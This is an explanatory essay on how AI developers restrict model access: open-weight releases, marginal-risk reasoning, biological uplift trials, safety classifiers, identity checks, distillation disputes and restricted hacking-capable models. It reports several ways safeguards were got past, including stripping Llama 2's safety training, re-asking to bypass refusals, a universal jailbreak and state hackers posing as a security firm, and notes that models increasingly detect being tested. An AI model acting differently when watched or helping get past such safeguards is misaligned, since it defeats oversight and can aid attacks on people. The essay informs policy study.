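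In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's research on the release of GPT-2, arranged the ways of releasing a model along a gradient. At one end, only the developer can use the model. Next come staged release, hosted access through a website, access through an API, models that anyone can download, and finally fully open models, whose training data and code are also published. As release becomes more open, outsiders can inspect and adapt a model more easily, but the developer is less able to prevent misuse. Staged release fits the gradient a little awkwardly because it describes a schedule, while the other categories describe what people can do. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages and warned that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

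### LLaMA and its successors

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan. Torrents let downloaders pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central site to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading. Within days a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In 2022 Shevlane had warned that a developer who gives software to a chosen group cannot be sure its members won't share it with others.

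Meta then stopped trying to choose its users and published Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission. The licence banned uses such as weapons development, but Meta could not reliably tell whether anyone was breaking it. That October, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

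Other companies, including Mistral in France and Alibaba in China, also published weights. In July 2024 Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it presented as competitive with the best closed models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Meta therefore gave up much less by publishing its weights than OpenAI would have.

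Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) suggest in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers could still monitor some use by working with the commercial hosting services where many people run open models. This would not cover anyone with a private copy. The researchers also point out that closed models are less secure than they look, because some companies let customers fine-tune them (train them further on examples they choose), which can also weaken safeguards.

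### Marginal risk

Nobody could recall Llama 2, so the useful question was what the next open model would add. The usual way to answer it is to compare two probabilities:

marginal risk = (probability of harm with the model − probability of harm without it) × severity of the harm

In a hypothetical example, a certain kind of attack would kill 10,000 people, and the chance of such an attack in a given year is 1.2% if a company publishes its new model. The total risk is 120 expected deaths a year, but how many of those deaths publishing the model would add depends on what would be available without it.

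| What attackers could use without the new model | Chance of attack without it | Marginal risk, in expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engines and textbooks | 1.0% | 20 |
| A hosted model whose safeguards sometimes fail | 1.1% | 10 |
| A similar open-weight model, already published | 1.19% | 1 |

The same model therefore looks twenty times as dangerous when compared with one baseline as it does when compared with another. People who disagree about open weights are often using different baselines without saying so.

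The simple formula also assumes that the model changes only the chance of an attack. If the model also raised the death toll from 10,000 to 15,000, the risk would rise from 100 expected deaths a year (1.0% of 10,000) to 180 (1.2% of 15,000), an increase of 80 instead of 20. If defenders instead used the model to reduce the yearly chance of an attack to 0.9%, and the death toll stayed at 10,000, publishing it would save ten lives a year on average.

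Comparing each release only with the one before it can also hide the total risk added by a series. If ten companies publish models in turn, and each model raises the chance of an attack by 0.05 percentage points over the previous one, each company can truthfully report that it added only five expected deaths a year, even though together they added fifty. OpenAI made the same kind of comparison, harmlessly, in the last step of its GPT-2 release, when it compared the full model with one it had released three months earlier.

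The hardest part is estimating the probabilities. In the example, the two differ by 0.2 percentage points. If each estimate could be off by 0.3 points, the real effect might be anything from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 0.8, so nobody could tell whether the model had made the world safer or more dangerous.

### The dispute over the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for studying a particular misuse. A researcher should first describe the threat and who would carry it out, then the existing risk, the existing defences, and the evidence that open models add to the risk. The last two steps are to assess how easily defenders could respond and to state the assumptions and uncertainties. The group applied these steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study might still be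 right about the danger.

The group reached different conclusions about its two examples. It judged the marginal risk low for one of them, the use of AI to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and the group knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model. Keeping a model closed would not obviously help either, because its owner would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's.

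The other example was fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open image generators, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open models let someone with little skill make images of a specific person, and there were already documented victims. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, so it was too late to stop them from spreading. The group judged the marginal risk considerable, and thought it more practical to act against models adapted for this purpose and the sites that hosted the images.

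The 2024 assessment of software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. This was research, not crime, but it makes the 2024 assumption hard to rely on.

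Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open-source development had done a great deal of good, but they opposed unrestricted release of some of the stronger models they expected soon, partly because users could remove the safeguards. They also doubted that AI would benefit from openness as other software does. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, a volunteer can write a fix and most users will install it. A dangerous ability in a model may have no simple fix, and people who want to exploit it would not install one anyway.

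Kapoor and colleagues judged that paper's discussion of cyberattacks incomplete because it did not establish how much risk existed without open models. The criticism is fair, but it does not answer the point about timing. Evidence that Llama 2 added little risk reveals little about a model several times as capable, and by the time real use provides evidence about the stronger model, its weights are public. But an argument from irreversible harm has the same weakness as Judge Warren's ruling on the hydrogen-bomb article. Seger and colleagues tried to avoid it by asking for a rigorous risk assessment before each decision. Such an assessment needs the same measurements that Kapoor and colleagues found missing, some of which researchers later tried to supply through experiments on uplift.

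Even when the measurements exist, the six steps are not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not include a way to compare risks with benefits or to assess the downsides of keeping a model closed. It also cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The US government decides to watch

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. One of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1.

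NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them and prepare to act, or accept or promote openness. It chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. A main reason, according to the passages of its report quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), was that even with a perfect forecast of what future models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

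This policy was reasonable for the models of 2024, when there was little sign that open weights had caused a catastrophe or soon would. But because nobody can recall published weights, it depended on officials noticing a dangerous ability before someone released a model that had it. NTIA recommended building the capacity to do that, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary review of leading models for hacking ability, but the review still left out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

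Most of the missing measurements have still not been made. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations of open models did not systematically compare the models with existing tools and closed models. They add that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because users can keep improving a model afterwards. Testing has also become less reliable, since leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues propose agreeing in advance on which developments should trigger a new evaluation.

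### The gap in late 2026

A restriction on a closed model can limit access to its capabilities only until open models catch up. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model and finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same level.

| Published | Who measured | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months on average |
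| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The best current estimates put open models about four months behind in general and a little over half a year behind in hacking. These figures do not show a steady trend. The UK institute found that the gap in hacking, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed, but Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of the institute's new range. The two organisations used different tests, so the difference may not mean that the gap has widened again. A figure in months can also mislead, because it measures the lag at the moment an open model catches up. Just before then, the best available open model is further behind.

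AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking ability. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in the Firefox experiment, matched the best closed models of four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so success in it does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

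Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open model they tried, refused a few tasks, but asking again got past the refusals. A long V4-Pro run against the simulated network cost about $1.19 at the advertised price, compared with $85 for either Opus model, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

The strongest closed models were still clearly ahead. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the leading American models. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had ever recorded. The institute could not tell from its July results how soon open models would make the same jump.

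Defenders also use open models. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to how a hospital would manage. A lead of six or seven months is too short for an organisation that takes a year to replace vulnerable equipment.

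## 2025 to early 2026: danger thresholds, identity checks and excluded countries

Companies that kept their models on their own servers could add restrictions at any time, and in 2025 they began adding many. In May Anthropic started blocking some biology requests to a new model, Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI activated its own biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent. Both companies acted because their tests could no longer rule out that the models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though neither had shown that its model could. By early 2026 OpenAI was also asking some users for identity documents, and Anthropic was refusing some companies as customers because of who owned them.

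### Restricting what a company cannot rule out

A safety framework is a company's published commitment to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. The company sets a threshold for a dangerous ability, tests each new model, and applies stronger protections to any model that reaches the threshold. Anthropic published its first framework in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

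Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold for the next level as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (a science or engineering degree, for example) in getting, making or using such weapons.

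The framework requires Anthropic to apply the stronger protections unless it has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. The result for Opus 4 was unclear, so the requirement applied. Anthropic also wanted to find the faults in its new safeguards before it badly needed them.

This resembles Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen-bomb article, in which the size of the possible disaster made up for weak evidence that it would happen. Anthropic's version is easier to defend because the company set out in advance what it would test, blocked a narrow set of requests and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. But the restriction lasted, and by September 2026, according to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic was treating several models as having the ability it had been unable to rule out in Opus 4.

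### The evidence on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do. RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI each published a trial of this kind in January 2024. Neither trial found a statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. In OpenAI's trial of 100 people, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students.

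Anthropic measured a larger effect with Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group using Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 score by the internet-only score and reported an uplift of 2.53 times.

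In its threat analysis, Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was just below the lower limit. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of 2.86. In groups of ten or fewer, chance could easily produce a difference that small.

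No model could have reached the upper limit, an uplift of 5 times, in this trial. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic's alternative limit was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore clear a model or give an inconclusive result, but it could not show that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's standard.

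The rest of the evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but it made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. It scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above the 0.8 that Anthropic treated as a sign of danger, and 0.72 on another. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. An older Claude model had beaten them on 18. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake, with or without Claude.

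ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated it "High" for biology, a label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The card acknowledged that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Earlier OpenAI models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements might each look minor but together take a model over it. This reasoning is sensible because comparing each release only with the one before can miss the cumulative change.

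OpenAI's evidence was thinner than Anthropic's. The biosecurity group SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four of them, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it gave the reasoning version the same precautionary rating.

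Few other companies had measured uplift in people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic, evidently leaving out OpenAI's from 2024. Most companies instead tested the model itself with questions, and those tests were becoming less useful. Epoch AI found that models scored nearly perfectly on most of the published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. If every new model beats the experts on a test, the test cannot show that any of them is safe. A company that relies on such tests and restricts every model it cannot show to be safe will end up restricting every leading model.

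### From a written plan to the laboratory

A trial that ends with a written plan measures whether the plan looks right to a grader. It does not show whether the person could get the materials, keep cells alive, notice contamination or work out why an experiment had failed. Biologists call skills learned mainly by doing "tacit knowledge". Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials were much weaker than a real-world test, but used similar limits to be cautious.

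AI turned out to help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience sets of difficult questions and design problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from them.

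Early laboratory trials were too small to establish much. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial with eight participants and fairly basic procedures. Claude made no visible difference, but both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that inexperience might not be much of a barrier. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial with five people in each group, where the results tended to favour the group using AI.

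The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial that summer, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff set goals but did not explain how to reach them, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

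In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 in the internet group (6.6%). The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The smaller steps show AI's effect more clearly. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a large one seems unlikely.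 Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, which began about a month after Anthropic had restricted it. The results came out in February 2026. They would have weakened the case for the new protections if Anthropic had had them in May 2025, because a 2.5-fold improvement in written plans had shrunk to a much smaller improvement in the laboratory. But a weak result for one year's models soon becomes outdated. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, works at the evaluation group METR. METR (2026) notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, so the models' knowledge far exceeded what novices managed to do with it.

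In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks to find where the help had failed. One task was to join the right pieces of DNA. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often on a model's advice. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. Clumsy laboratory work was therefore a smaller obstacle than the original count suggested.

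The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone else up to 41%. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Inexperience may also offer little protection because, as Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025) had gone further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that existing models could already guide a motivated user. But few people in the Active Site trial finished even its simplified tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

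Even a precise measure of laboratory uplift would not measure danger, because most people who learn to grow a virus don't want to hurt anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Nobody has yet published an equally large trial with newer models, and companies still rely on small text-based trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of whether Reflection's new model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. That is the right comparison for marginal risk, but the trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is in the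 early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Classifiers that stop an answer

The protections Anthropic switched on for Opus 4 had two parts. The first was tighter security around the model's weights, because a thief who copied them would get the model without its filters. For example, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes the weights hard to smuggle out because the file is so large. The second was a set of "constitutional classifiers", which scan each request, and each answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway.

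To build the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permitted ones, and ones that may be legitimate but are close to dangerous ones. A language model then generates many examples of each, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not try to hide single well-known facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, because it thought the danger came from help over many steps. Its main worry was the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject.

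Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had published the first results a few months earlier, in January 2025. They invited people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none found one. But this version also refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the team built a more practical one and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts.

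| Measure | Without classifiers | With the practical version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary user traffic | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

A safeguard that lets through 4.4% of jailbreak attempts would be poor protection for a single dangerous fact. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 different jailbreaks would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The safeguard protects much better against a project that needs dozens of correct answers, unless the attacker finds one jailbreak that works for all of them. In a public test in February 2025, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

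The added refusals are also few on average, at roughly one extra refusal in every 260 conversations, but that average includes people who asked for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. False positives, Anthropic's term for harmless requests that the classifiers block, presumably fall mostly on people who work on pathogens and toxins, so the average is a poor guide to how often the model will refuse to help a virologist.

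The added computing cost fell quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version of its classifiers that added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless traffic. It runs a check that needs very little computing power on every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. This made the protections less of a nuisance and removed one of the main reasons not to use them on other subjects, as Volokh's cost argument would predict. Anthropic had considered covering other weapons from the start, and by June 2026 its classifiers also covered hacking.

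### From blocked answers to identified users

A classifier cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist who asks the same question. Anthropic therefore exempted some customers from parts of the blocking when it launched Opus 4. They had to have an existing relationship with Anthropic, which checked that they were legitimate organisations, had basic security and had followed its rules. Anthropic continued to monitor them and could switch the classifiers back on.

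Arrangements like this, in which vetted users get abilities that the company withholds from the public, are called trusted access. They resemble the failed plan for sharing the 2011 bird-flu papers, but Anthropic could carry out its version because it dealt with a small number of institutions it knew. An independent scientist who had no relationship with the company had no obvious way to get access.

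In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API, a check that almost any developer could attempt. Someone from the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document from a country that OpenAI serves, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. Many developers needed verification to use o3, which OpenAI released the same month.

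GPT-3's first users had only told OpenAI who they were and what they planned to build, whereas the new check required proof of identity. This makes it harder for someone OpenAI has banned to return under a new name, and for one person to open hundreds of accounts, though it doesn't show what a person intends to do. Limiting the number of accounts matters more for preventing someone from copying a model than from making a weapon. OpenAI also required verification to see summaries of o3's reasoning. Those summaries would be useful for training a rival model, so OpenAI was probably also trying to protect its investment.

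OpenAI applied the same method to hacking in February 2026, when it released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, and it again said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If OpenAI's systems flagged a request as suspicious, they could send it to the older GPT-5.2 instead, a practice known as fallback.

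Users who wanted the newer model for security work could join OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could apply for whole teams, and researchers who needed fewer restrictions could ask for an invitation. OpenAI gave a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code as an example of dual use. Verified users still could not use the model to steal data, write malware or test systems without permission.

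This was probably a reasonable trade for most security professionals, since an identity check takes minutes and a model that keeps refusing is useless to them. It was worse for people who had good reasons to stay anonymous or who lacked identity documents from a country on OpenAI's list. Trusted access also lets OpenAI judge what counts as a good reason for using the model.

### Countries and owners

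OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but for a while it did little to stop developers there from reaching its API through servers elsewhere. In June 2024 it told some of them in writing that it would block traffic from unsupported places starting on 9 July. It gave little public explanation. Chinese companies including Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered the affected developers discounts and help with moving to their own models. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, said nothing had changed for its eligible Chinese customers.

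In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation controlled from a country where it does not sell its products, including any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. A rule based only on location would not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. The ownership rule also applies to countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, but it mattered most for China. A Singapore start-up 60% owned by a Chinese company could no longer use Claude, even if its staff were all Singaporean and wanted it only for customer service.

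Anthropic argued that laws in these countries can force companies to share data or work with intelligence services, wherever their offices are. It also worried that such companies could use Claude to help their militaries or to train competing models. These are reasons to distrust a government, and the rule applies them to every business within that government's reach. The rule covers all of Anthropic's models, however capable, and requires no evidence that the customer has done anything wrong.

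There was soon evidence that the danger was real, and that the ban on Chinese-owned customers would do little against people who lied about who they were. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a small number of them. They got past the model's refusals by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm.

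An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would reduce revenue by an amount in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, when the company's annualized revenue was more than $5 billion. Giving up a few per cent of revenue is some evidence that the company was sincere about its reasons for the rule, but it would also make commercial sense if the company expected the excluded customers to copy its product.

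### The distillation dispute

Companies routinely use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Their terms of service usually forbid customers, including American ones, from using it to build a competitor.

In January 2025 OpenAI said that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work, and that people linked to the company had disguised where their requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

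| Company accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | What it was mainly after, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Programming, use of software tools, and image analysis |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

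Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check the attribution. How much the companies gained is even less certain. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), 16 million exchanges would total about 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many.

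That comparison understates the value of the copied material, because a model can learn much more from a leading model's worked example than from the same length of ordinary web text. It still suggests that distillation could have improved these models without being the source of most of their abilities. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges.

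Anthropic argues that copied models are a security risk because they may lack safeguards, which would spread dangerous abilities to armies, intelligence services and, if the copier publishes the weights, everyone else. The UK institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had weak refusals, which supports the claim about safeguards. But a model lacks safeguards because its developer did not add effective ones, whether or not the developer copied another model. Distillation adds to the danger only by making such a model more capable, or capable sooner, and nobody has measured the size of this effect.

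The commercial reason does not depend on any such measurement. Programming and the use of software tools are among the main things Anthropic sells, and any company that can copy them cheaply is a competitor. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024. Critics also found it odd that Anthropic complained about copying, since it had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. The criticism is fair as a point about consistency, but it does not affect whether the copies are dangerous.

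The commercial reason explains the breadth of the restrictions better than the security reason does. A company worried only about weapons would protect its answers on biology and hacking, but would not need to stop a rival from learning how Claude organises a spreadsheet. The security reason is stronger for programming, because the skills that let a model repair software also help it break in, and Moonshot and MiniMax both publish their models' weights. If distillation shortens the lag between closed and open models by two months, defenders lose about a third of the half-year or so they currently have. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided an estimate of how much distillation shortens that lag.

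These companies got around the ban on Chinese customers by buying access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests used for copying with those from ordinary customers. Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers had exploited the special programmes for these groups most. It also said it was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for legitimate customers.

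## April to June 2026: invitation-only models and blocked topics

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, but diverted requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older model. It also secretly weakened some answers about building AI, but dropped the secrecy within two days.

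### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had mostly sold their new models to everyone and blocked particular requests. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

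Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to have a head start. It formed Project Glasswing with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and let more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software use the model. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

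On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, and it had admitted about 200.

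The French company Mistral began developing a model for European banks that had no access to Mythos. Anthropic turned down a member of a Chinese think tank who had asked for access at a conference in Singapore.

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private Discord channel had got into the model without an invitation on the day of the announcement. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. Anthropic hosted the model, so it could still shut intruders out. But each partner or contractor with access adds another way for the restriction to fail, and in June Anthropic quadrupled the number of partners.

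OpenAI also introduced two restricted models in April. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of its general model GPT-5.4, trained to refuse fewer requests for security work. OpenAI offered it to vetted members of Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme it had started in February. GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, went to selected organisations. *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to 16 Countries* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing a successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber, called GPT-5.5-Cyber, by early June.

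OpenAI's approach restricted ordinary users less than Anthropic's. Anyone could buy GPT-5.4, and only the more permissive version required vetting. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for every purpose, even accounting software and translation, saying it had no safeguards strong enough to separate those uses from hacking.

### How dangerous was Mythos Preview?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the main independent tests. Its first report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model.

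It had almost no advantage on easier puzzles. It solved more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today. The improvement was therefore mainly in completing long attacks, which matters more to a real attacker than solving one puzzle.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the original Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be luck. AISI also points out that the undefended networks were small and that the models started with access to them.

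Results from real software were more impressive. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, which millions of people use. That was over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

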